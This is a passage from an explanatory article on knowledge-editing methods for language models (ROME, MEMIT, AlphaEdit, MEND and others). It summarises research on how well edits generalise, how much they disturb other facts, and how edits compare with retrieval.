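Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference as ROME treating the new fact as an equality that must hold exactly, while MEMIT finds a least-squares fit to the new and old facts together. With the same numbers as before, MEMIT's rule gives −0.79 for Westmere instead of −1, and 0.88 for Eastmere. In practice, MEMIT multiplies C by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count.

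MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. The change to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current signal and the desired one. The program then runs the model again, because a change to one layer affects the keys in the next. The change to layer 4 closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until the change to layer 8 closes the rest.

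After MEMIT edited 10,000 Counterfact facts into GPT-J at once, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of their rewordings. It preferred the true answer for 73.7% of questions about neighbouring subjects, down from 83.5% before the edits. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEMIT can change only factual associations, with no clear way to extend it to other kinds of knowledge.

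AlphaEdit replaces the trade-off between new and old facts with a restriction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, first find the directions that old keys do not use, known as the null space, from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. A projection matrix P then removes everything else from the update. For the first batch of edits, the rule is

Δ = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and keeps the change from growing too large. For later batches, the rule has a further term that protects earlier edits. In the two-weight memory, an exact edit that moves only along the second direction gives (1, −2), the solution that gets both towns right.

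Fang and colleagues prove that such an update leaves the output for the preserved keys unchanged, but the proof applies only to directions that those keys never use. Real models have hardly any such directions, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the old keys use it, is no more than 0.01. In the ROME example, the values are 1 and 0.1, so neither direction would qualify and AlphaEdit could change nothing. If the second value were 0.001, that direction would qualify, but an old key could still have an entry of about 0.03 there. Changing the second weight by −2 would then shift that key's answer by about 0.06. The guarantee also covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

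MEND uses small trained editor networks, not a fixed formula, to convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted change. A network that took in the whole gradient of a large weight matrix would be enormous, but *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) uses the fact that each token's gradient is the product of two vectors, an error signal and the layer's input. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the editor network therefore takes in 8,192 numbers for each token instead of 16.8 million. It alters the two vectors, and their product becomes the edit. The network learns to do this from example edits, so the result depends on those examples.

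Meng and colleagues compared ROME with MEND and with fine-tuning a single layer, making one Counterfact edit at a time in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give how often the model preferred the new answer, and the last gives how often it preferred the true answer for a neighbouring subject:

| Method | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Neighbouring subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
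| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND trained on Counterfact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every method passes the reliability test, so passing it is weak evidence of a good edit. In one example, the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. When they used MEND, the model also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. When they used ROME, the model kept Millikan's field unchanged and described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine. However, volunteers judged ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from a more cautious form of fine-tuning, a drawback these scores don't capture.

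### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where facts are stored. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, edits generalized best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested.

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts in GPT-J one by one. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits to those usual layers still worked.

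The researchers then measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained. Layer choice alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME rarely fails. It averaged more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

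They don't conclude that tracing is useless. It helped show that the last token of the subject matters, and edits at that token do work better on average. They argue that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but not where a change would best alter the answer. Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A strong enough signal from one layer can then override what several others contribute. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have at least one alternative set of layers that can produce the answer.

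The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, so larger models could behave differently. Still, they show that an edit to layer 6 can change the answer even when the model stores the fact elsewhere, which removes one reason to think that a successful edit has replaced the old fact.

### Protecting old facts can weaken the new one

The matrix C protects old facts by steering the change into directions that few old keys use. A rewording of the edited question may differ from the original in exactly those directions. Suppose a second way of asking about Westmere has the key (0.8, 0.6), which has an overlap of 0.96 with the edited key. The updates described above give these answers:

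| Update | Westmere (target −1) | Westmere, reworded (target −1) | Eastmere (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step | −1 | −0.74 | 0.04 |
| ROME | −1 | −0.45 | 0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.79 | −0.29 | 0.88 |
| Second direction only | −1 | −0.40 | 1 |

All three protective updates preserve Eastmere far better than the plain step, but they transfer less of the correction to the reworded question. This is because C⁻¹ multiplies differences in the second direction by ten.

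*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) found this effect in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Liu, Si and colleagues edited several facts about the same subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The model repeated the new facts when a prompt matched the original statement but often failed when the prompt was a question or an instruction. The keys hardly differed between these forms, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 means the same direction).

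The researchers compared two distances. One is how far the edit's output moves when the prompt changes form. The other is how much random noise the new value can absorb before the model starts to lose the right answer:

| Measure | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Movement with C | 26.1 |
| Movement with the identity matrix instead of C | 17.4 |
| Noise tolerated after several edits to one subject | 23.3 |
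| Noise tolerated after a single edit | 92.9 |

A single edit tolerates so much noise that the extra movement should seldom matter. The tolerance shrinks with several edits to one subject, because ROME and MEMIT use the same key for every fact about a subject. One value has to produce both the right chief executive and the right headquarters, and the gradients for the two facts are nearly perpendicular. The movement then exceeds the tolerance, and replacing C brings it back within it.

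Liu and colleagues propose a method that drops C and trains the value on several forms of prompt. They argue that C is redundant because the keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular, with an average similarity of about 0.04 in their comparison. Their argument for removing this protection is reasonable for a single edit, but weaker for thousands of edits, where small overlaps add up, and for neighbouring subjects, whose keys overlap more than average.

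### Old answers that survive an edit

If one layer can override the others, an edited model may still contain the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by switching off a small selection of the weights that ROME or MEMIT had edited. They chose the selection using one set of edits and then tried it on different ones. They counted an edit as reversed if the model now gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one:

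| Method | Model | Weights switched off | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

For MEMIT, the percentages refer to one of the several layers it edits. Before the researchers switched off any weights, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7.2% of the time. Removing weights can't add thousands of forgotten answers back to a model, so most of those facts must have survived the edit. The unseen edits involved the same ten relations as the others, so it is unclear whether the same selection would work for other kinds of fact.

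Holmov and colleagues think ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact by adding a very strong signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the answer as usual, and attention in later layers then concentrated on that signal. Feed-forward networks in those layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The average probability of the new answer was 87%, compared with 4.5% for the old answer in the original model. Switching off the selected weights removed the excess attention. In Llama 3.2 the pattern was similar but much weaker, and both probabilities were below 0.1%.

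When the researchers kept the selected weights switched off during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the edits need this mechanism. Most edits apparently do, but more than a third succeeded without it. The researchers did not test AlphaEdit or MEND.

When an edit updates the name of a mayor, it may do no harm if the old answer, "Ana Ruiz", is only suppressed, as long as the model answers "Tom Beck". Suppression matters more when someone edits a model to remove private information, since the information may still be there.

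### Answers that change with the form of the question

A different kind of question can bring back the old answer after an edit, even if the weights don't change again. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B Instruct and then offered the model a choice between its old answer and the new one. They tested AlphaEdit and two newer methods: RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train its editor, and UltraEdit, which needs no such training.

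The table compares this with two common ways of testing an edit. In the most lenient, the evaluator gives the model the correct earlier tokens before testing each new one. If the answer is "Tom Beck", the model receives "Tom" before it has to produce "Beck", even if it would have started with "Ana". In the stricter one, the model writes the whole answer by itself.

| Method | Correct earlier tokens supplied | Model writes the whole answer | Model chooses between old and new |
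|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer nearly three quarters of the time but chose it from the two options less than half the time. The researchers call this surface compliance. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that RLEdit and UltraEdit scored below the unedited model on the choice test, but in both accounts the two methods score far below AlphaEdit. RLEdit did poorly on the choice test even though, on the open question, the log-probability of the new answer was on average 8.17 higher than that of the old one, a ratio of about 3,500 to 1.

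Gu and colleagues take these results to mean that the edits make the model give the new answer without replacing what it has stored. A milder explanation is that an edit aimed at the open question can miss the multiple-choice one, because, as Elhelo and colleagues found, even unedited models use partly different components for the two forms. Under either explanation, a user who asks the multiple-choice question gets the old answer.

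A model edited with AlphaEdit did about as well on the choice test as when it wrote its own answers, so surface compliance isn't inevitable. But AlphaEdit also disturbed unrelated answers the most. When the model wrote the whole answer, its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 16.2% to 12.4% after AlphaEdit, but was 16.7% after UltraEdit.

The researchers also put short passages in the prompt. When the passage supported the new answer, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than any of the edited models did without a passage. When it supported the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, versus 14.0% for the unedited model. An outdated article in the prompt can therefore undo an edit, at least for that question.

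In a last experiment, Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times. They first put in the correct answers, then false ones, then the correct ones again, much as a mayor might lose office and later win it back. The table shows how often the model chose the answer from the latest round:

| Method | Correct answer | False answer | Correct answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
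| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The second round may have been harder partly because its answers were false, but that can't explain why every method scored lower in the third round than in the first, since both used the same facts. Changing a triple in a knowledge graph and then changing it back restores the original triple, but these models did not return to the state they were in after the first edit.

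## What else should change when one fact changes

When Tom Beck replaces Ana Ruiz as mayor of Eastmere, the mayor's party changes from the Greens to the Liberals. The town hall will probably get a new press officer too, though Beck might keep the old one. The location of the town's river does not change. An editor usually supplies only one question, "Who is the mayor of Eastmere?", and its new answer, which don't indicate which other answers should change.

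Editing methods fail to update facts that follow from the new one, and they alter unrelated facts. For many edits, researchers also don't agree on what a perfect method would do.

### Edits with no definite outcome

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve problems, several of which would remain even if the editing algorithms worked perfectly. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. To test a model after this edit, an evaluator has to decide what probability the model should give to Obama being American, and nobody knows the right figure. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but people can't always tell which world that is. Edits that only deny something often have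 this problem. If Britain's prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other possible homes and little reason to prefer one.

The right response to a new fact also depends on what else a reasoner believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are still unseen. If every raven so far has been black, the apple proves the claim when it is the last object in the world, but is almost no evidence when there are billions more to see. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Suppose they hear that the mayor of Eastmere is a Liberal. Someone who is sure that Ruiz is in office would conclude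 that she has changed parties, while someone who knows that an election was due might conclude that she lost it. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers.

Edits also usually lack context. People treat a claim differently depending on whether it comes from an election office, a rumour or a joke, but an editing algorithm typically receives only "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source. Developers want a model to accept their corrections and resist false claims from untrustworthy users, but the usual tests don't distinguish between the two. The edit also doesn't indicate whether the old fact has expired or was always wrong. A knowledge graph can mark an expired fact with an end date and a wrong one with a deprecated rank.

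A language model also may not have beliefs to revise. It learned from texts by many authors, and some researchers think it simulates those authors rather than holding views of its own. If so, an edit might change its answers when it imitates one kind of writer but not when it imitates another. Others compare a model to a database, which has no aim of being consistent, and hold the model's developers responsible for any contradictions. Training that rewards truthful answers pushes a model towards a single coherent view, but nobody knows how far.

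Even if a model has beliefs, a few training steps on one answer may not revise them rationally. Hase and colleagues point out that models learn from fixed collections of text and fixed human judgements, and neither requires a model to work out what follows from new information. They mention an encouraging exception: models sometimes learn more from sources that proved informative earlier in fine-tuning.

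### A world where the right answer is known

Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset to measure edits against an exact standard. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that a person's school affects their likely occupation and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. From these facts they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, some of them contradictory, and trained a model with 83 million weights on this text alone. The model learned more than 90% of the facts.

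The standard is a Bayesian reasoner, a program that counts the statements in the same text and turns the counts into probabilities. It treats an edit as additional evidence, worth either 1,000 more sentences or just enough to make the new fact at least 95% probable. For a fact that depends on another, such as an occupation, it calculates

probability of an occupation = sum over schools of (probability of the school × share of its students in that occupation).

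Suppose the text has Tom Beck at a school of architecture, where 80% of students become architects and 5% politicians. An edit moves him to a school of government, where 10% become architects and 60% politicians. If the reasoner is 95% sure of the first school before the edit and 95% sure of the second one afterwards, it gets:

| | Architect | Politician |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10% = 76.5% | 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.8% |
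| After the edit | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5% | 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 60% = 57.3% |

His most likely occupation is now politician, although he could still be an architect.

The researchers edited the model with LoRA at rank 1, a method that other studies had found competitive with ROME. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the one the reasoner considered most likely. These are the results for edits that should have changed the answer to a second fact:

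| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The model fell from 97% to 1% because the right answer changed and it almost never gave the new one. This doesn't mean that it forgot the second fact. In one case, the researchers changed the university of a woman named Grace Stone Coates. Her likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't update it. The edit didn't even carry over when the researchers added "is true" to the end of the same sentence.

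The model may be too small to do better. It had memorized sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" without learning what the words mean, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might handle edits more successfully. They also tried only one editing method. The standard is also questionable, because it bases the expected occupation on the school alone, even when other sentences state the person's occupation. This is correct in the artificial world, where the occupation in each such sentence is drawn independently from the odds for the school. In the real world, someone who had often read that Beck is an architect would still think so after learning that he attended a different school.

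### Consequences that follow with certainty

Larger models had already failed on consequences that leave no room for doubt. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark with 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones. It has six kinds of test. If an editor adds Nora as a sister of Tom Beck, who already has a brother called Paul, the tests would be:

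| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nora's brother? | Tom Beck |
| Compositionality I | What does Tom Beck's sister do for a living? | Nora's job |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sister of Eastmere's mayor? | Nora |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Thomas Beck's sister? | Nora |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Tom Beck have besides Nora? | Paul |
| Relation specificity | Where was Tom Beck born? | Same as before |

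The scores cover only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. Even so, editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% correct, depending on the model. When questions used another name for the subject, at least 86.8% of answers were correct in every setting. In GPT-2 XL, however, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of composition.

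Its score on relation specificity was also only 37.6%. This test asks about other facts about the edited subject that the model answered correctly before the edit and that should have stayed the same. The locality tests in Counterfact miss most of this damage because they ask about different subjects. ROME is especially prone to it because it uses the same key for every question about Tom Beck.

In most of the failures, the edit had changed the model's answer about a related fact without making it correct. In a sample of wrong answers from LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, after edits with ROME, 20.5% were the original answer. Another 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and the remaining 34.5% were different wrong answers or unrelated text.

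The logical consequences of an edit were harder to get right for popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of them right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject.

The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Averaged over the benchmark, this beat ROME by 29 points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. These models are now old, and the prompt had the advantage of containing exactly the fact that the question needed.

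### Questions that take several steps

MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, contains questions that combine two to four facts, at least one of which has been edited. It became the standard test of whether edits carry over, although many of its answers were wrong. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found errors that affected up to 33% or 76% of the cases, depending on the version of the benchmark and how many facts are edited.

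Most of the errors come from clashes between cases. One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while the expected answer to another depends on his real citizenship. A system that applies the edit consistently is marked wrong on the second case. Editing 100 cases spoiled 2,013 of the 3,000 in the most popular version, and 1,421 of the 1,868 in a version based on real changes over time. The original study avoided these clashes by testing only edited cases, but such a test can't detect damage to other facts. Edits could still clash with each other, which affected 998 cases when all 3,000 were edited. In 672 cases, the question left out a step. For example, one asks for Albert Mohler's religion when the expected answer is his employer's religion.

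The benchmark's errors lowered the scores of the better systems most. On the popular version with 1,000 edited cases, correcting the errors raised the score of MeLLo, an early system, from 14.4% to 14.6%, and that of GWalk, a new one, from 36.1% to 57.4%.

GWalk, which Zhong and colleagues designed, is close to the knowledge graph in the Eastmere example. It stores only the edited facts, as triples, and relies on the language model for all others. Asked for the official language of the country of which Karl Alvarez is a citizen, it works as follows:

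1. The model splits the question into a starting name, "Karl Alvarez", and two links, "citizenship" and "official language".
2. The program looks for a triple that matches the name and the first link. If there is one, it takes the country from that triple. If not, the model answers from its weights.
3. The program repeats the search with that country and the second link.

An edit to Alvarez's citizenship therefore changes the final answer too. On another corrected version, with all cases edited, GWalk using Mistral 7B answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.3% for MeLLo, which stores edits as sentences. Zhong and colleagues argue that searching for a name and a link brings up fewer irrelevant edits than searching for similar sentences. GWalk still got almost half the questions wrong, so following links did not remove the errors in splitting questions, matching names and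 recalling unedited facts.

Models can score much higher when they have been trained to reason with supplied facts. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) trains a model to go through the new facts, decide which are relevant, and apply those. This method raised Qwen2.5-7B to 90.2% on the popular version of MQuAKE, and irrelevant facts in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 6.3%. The result is good evidence that a fairly small model can work out consequences when the prompt contains the right facts, but weaker evidence that it can do so for facts outside the benchmark, because the training questions came from another part of MQuAKE, which has only 37 kinds of relation. Zhong and colleagues had raised the same concern about an earlier system.

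Methods that change the weights are still far behind. Wizwand's *Multi-hop Knowledge Editing on MQuAKE CF v2*, a leaderboard of published results, lists scores from December 2025. The unedited model scored 69.1 on two-step questions with their original answers. The best editing method, EtCon, scored 24.2 with the new answers, and MEMIT scored 1.1. These scores are low partly because the edits themselves often failed. On the edited facts, EtCon scored 54.1 and MEMIT scored 0.4, so we can learn almost nothing from MEMIT's result about how well a successful edit carries over to two-step questions.

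The order of the steps may be one obstacle. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change early layers, where the edit takes effect as the model reads the subject's name. In "Who is the mayor of the town where Mia Beck was born?", the name Eastmere never appears, so the model has to work out the town first, and by then processing may be past the edited layers. *CaKE* (2025) compares these methods with IFMET, which also edits later layers to improve such answers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. But order can't be the whole explanation, because on RippleEdits, ROME did about as badly in GPT-2 XL when the edited fact came first (37.9%) as when it came second (37.7%).

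### New facts that turn up where they don't belong

A model can also apply a new fact too widely. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) studies this with 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords. In one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

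The researchers trained on each text separately, placing it in 20 to 40 batches of ordinary training data. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour, and calculated

priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ its probability before).

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 2% for sand and from 0.02% to 0.2% for polluted water, the ratios are 200 and 10, and the score is their average, 105. The score can therefore be high even when the final probability is small, although the researchers confirmed that models wrote the keyword more often as the score rose.

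The best predictor of the score was how surprising the keyword had been. The keyword spread to other prompts if the model had given it a probability below about one in 1,000 in its original text, and hardly spread otherwise. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. Seeing a text three times, once every 20 batches, was enough to produce it. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

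The error-times-overlap rule would predict something like this, because a surprising word produces a large error and prompts about colours overlap a lot. If the same holds for names, a model that learns of an unexpected election winner would be more likely to name that person as the mayor of other towns than if a favourite had won. But the rule may not be the full explanation. In PaLM-2, a keyword spread further as the model learned the text better, while Gemma and Llama did not show this pattern, and Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

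They found two remedies. The first rewrites the text to spread the surprise over several words, for example by describing a bright orange-red pigment before naming it as vermilion. For the texts that had spread most, this reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in the other two models. The second discards the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM-2 it reduced the score by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text. It is unknown why the largest changes matter more for the unwanted effect than for the wanted one. The link between surprise and spreading was also much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

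### Do popular facts spread more errors?

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which correct answers a model loses when trained on false facts. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and things, and checked each fact against Wikidata. They then trained four open models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, on false facts such as Lyon being the capital of France. For each false fact, they used LoRA to train on 150 questions about it, mixed with 500 others meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Afterwards they tested facts one to five links away in the graph, using only those the model had answered correctly before the training.

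In about 139,000 such tests, 36% of the answers became wrong, ranging from 21% to 52% across models. Similar names accounted for few of these errors. When two names were nearly identical, 64% of the answers became wrong, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues measure a fact's popularity by how many facts in the graph have the same answer, so a fact whose answer is "United States" is very popular. After a nearby change, all four models were more likely to start getting popular facts wrong than rare ones. This doesn't contradict studies in which rare facts were harder to learn and keep, because the researchers tested only facts that the model answered correctly before the change.

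The paper's title claims that changing a popular fact does more damage to other facts than changing a rare one, but the evidence is mixed. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B. Yet in a later test of the same model, with ten changes of each kind, changes to popular facts made an average of 80.5% of the tested answers wrong, while changes to rare facts made 85.1% wrong.

It is also doubtful that errors spread along the links of the graph. In that later test, which covered 30 changes, 94% of answers one link away became wrong, but so did 75% of those five links away, where hardly any connection remains. When the researchers trained 100 false facts from Counterfact into the same model, it lost 89.9% of its correct answers about unrelated people and things. This looks more like general forgetting than errors spreading from one fact to the next. The researchers also counted every changed answer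 as an error, although a few may have been proper consequences of the false fact.

Popularity was still useful for choosing what to protect. Zhang and colleagues penalized changes in the model's output on 100 questions with popular answers, far from the changed facts in the graph. On Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the share of answers that became wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7% for randomly chosen questions and 71.6% for questions with rare answers. With 100 false facts from MQuAKE, the share fell from 89.7% to 41.4%, but losing two fifths of what the model knew to learn 100 facts is still too much for practical use.

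### What a graph would have done

A graph would avoid the vermilion problem, because a triple about joy has no effect on a triple about sand. But it would do no better than the edited model in the artificial world at updating probable consequences. If an editor replaced Tom Beck's school, for example, the graph would still return "architect".

To change the occupation as well, the graph would need a probabilistic rule connecting schools to occupations. The Bayesian reasoner has such a rule because it combines counts of separate statements with a list of five dependencies between relations, which Hase and colleagues wrote by hand. An explicit store can therefore handle probable consequences if someone has specified which facts depend on which others. Specifying these dependencies is feasible for ten relations in an artificial world but much harder for everything a newspaper might report.

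RippleEdits can't provide a fair comparison either. Cohen and colleagues took its answers from Wikidata and used hand-written rules for 54 relations to derive those that require logical inference. A graph with the same rules would get every answer right by construction, but it wouldn't derive anything the rules leave out.

Language models have learned many regularities that nobody has written down as rules, such as that mayors usually live in the towns they govern. The results with "Imagine that" suggest that a model can apply some of this knowledge to a new fact in its prompt, even when it doesn't do so after being trained on the same fact. The questions about Bob's colleagues in the tests of ERASE showed that models don't do this reliably. Graphs and models therefore have different gaps, and a system that combines them could use each to fill some of the other's.

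### Whether to edit models at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that editing is the wrong way to correct a model's factual errors. They write that it "cannot be trusted as a systematic remedy", and that presenting it as one encourages people to rely on models for facts. They prefer methods with clearer goals. Retrieval keeps facts separate from the ability to use language, and attribution links what a model writes to identifiable sources. Concept erasure removes a whole concept from a model's processing to prevent systematic bias. They see some value in editing as a way to study how models work, but think that nobody should use a language model for a purpose that depends on editing.

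Hase and colleagues share many of these doubts about current methods but reject the conclusion. They argue that models in use need to learn new facts over time, and that people need control over individual beliefs in a model, including beliefs about morality and which goals are worth pursuing. They consider this important for safety. Retrieval also leaves the old facts in the weights, where they can conflict with the new ones, as Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge.

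For facts about mayors and football clubs, the experiments support Pinter and Elhadad. A fact in the prompt has led to better answers about its consequences than the same fact in the weights, and removing it has no side effects on the model. The argument for editing is stronger where nobody can put the correction in the prompt. Adding a statement to a store doesn't remove private information from a model, and a search for relevant facts may never find a belief that affects how a model acts in thousands of different situations.

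## What many edits in a row do to a model

Edits that each do almost no harm can do a lot of harm together. Suppose each edit spoils one in 1,000 of the model's other correct answers, picked at random. A test of 100 unrelated questions would usually show no damage after one edit, because the chance that all 100 answers survive is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. After 1,000 edits, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ of the old answers, or about 37%, would still be correct. The model would also lose many of the facts added by earlier edits, because later edits can spoil those too.

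Real models often fail more suddenly than this. Ren and colleagues edited facts from zsRE into Llama 3.1 8B one after another and measured how many of the edited facts the model answered correctly:

| Edits made | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 79% | 80% | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% | 73% | 0% | 4% |
| 50 | 83% | 75% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 500 | 80% | 71% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
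| 1,000 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Full set | 69% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

After one edit, ROME and AlphaEdit look about equally good, but ROME ruins a model within 50 edits. MEMIT lasts longer, declining only slowly up to 500 edits, and then fails without much warning. WISE did hardly any better than the unedited model, which got 2.7% right.

### Tests that supplied part of the answer

MEND and WISE did far better than this in the studies that introduced them. One reason is that many older tests used teacher forcing, a lenient scoring method that gives the model the correct earlier tokens. If the correct answer is "Tom Beck", a model that would have answered "Ana Ruiz" can still score 50% by producing "Beck" after being given "Tom". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) had already criticized such tests as misleading.

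Ren and colleagues had each model write its answer unaided, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether the meaning matched the right answer. Its judgments matched people's in 96% of 250 cases. Under these conditions, even a single edit worked at most 83% of the time in the table above, though earlier studies had reported nearly perfect scores. The marking can't explain all the low scores. WISE's 3% after one edit is so low that its settings may not have suited this model, since it scored 31% on Llama 2 13B.

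### Four tests after the full set of edits

The researchers also compared the edited models with a simple form of retrieval called selective contextual reasoning, or SCR. It stores the new facts as text and filters the closest matches before adding them to the prompt. These are the scores on Llama 3.1 8B after the full set of zsRE edits:

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Consequence of the edit |
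|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND, AdaLoRA, FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| PMET | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AdaLoRA and FT-L are forms of fine-tuning, while RECT and PMET are related to ROME and MEMIT. A score of zero on every test means the model no longer gave any usable answers. Of the methods that change existing weights, only AlphaEdit taught the model most of the facts, but the model could seldom work out what followed from them. SCR did much better on these consequences but still got more than half of them wrong.

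The column for unrelated questions probably shows how often an answer matched a reference answer. Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model, but by that definition the unedited model would score 100%, and it scores only 14.3%. A separate check compared each model's outputs on unrelated questions with the original model's. After the full run of edits, 1.3% of AlphaEdit's outputs were identical to the original ones, against 46.0% for SCR, 67.2% for WISE and 100% for GRACE. Identical wording is a strict standard, but AlphaEdit still disturbed far more than the 14.3 and 8.4 in the table suggest, and SCR, the retrieval method, altered more than half of the outputs.

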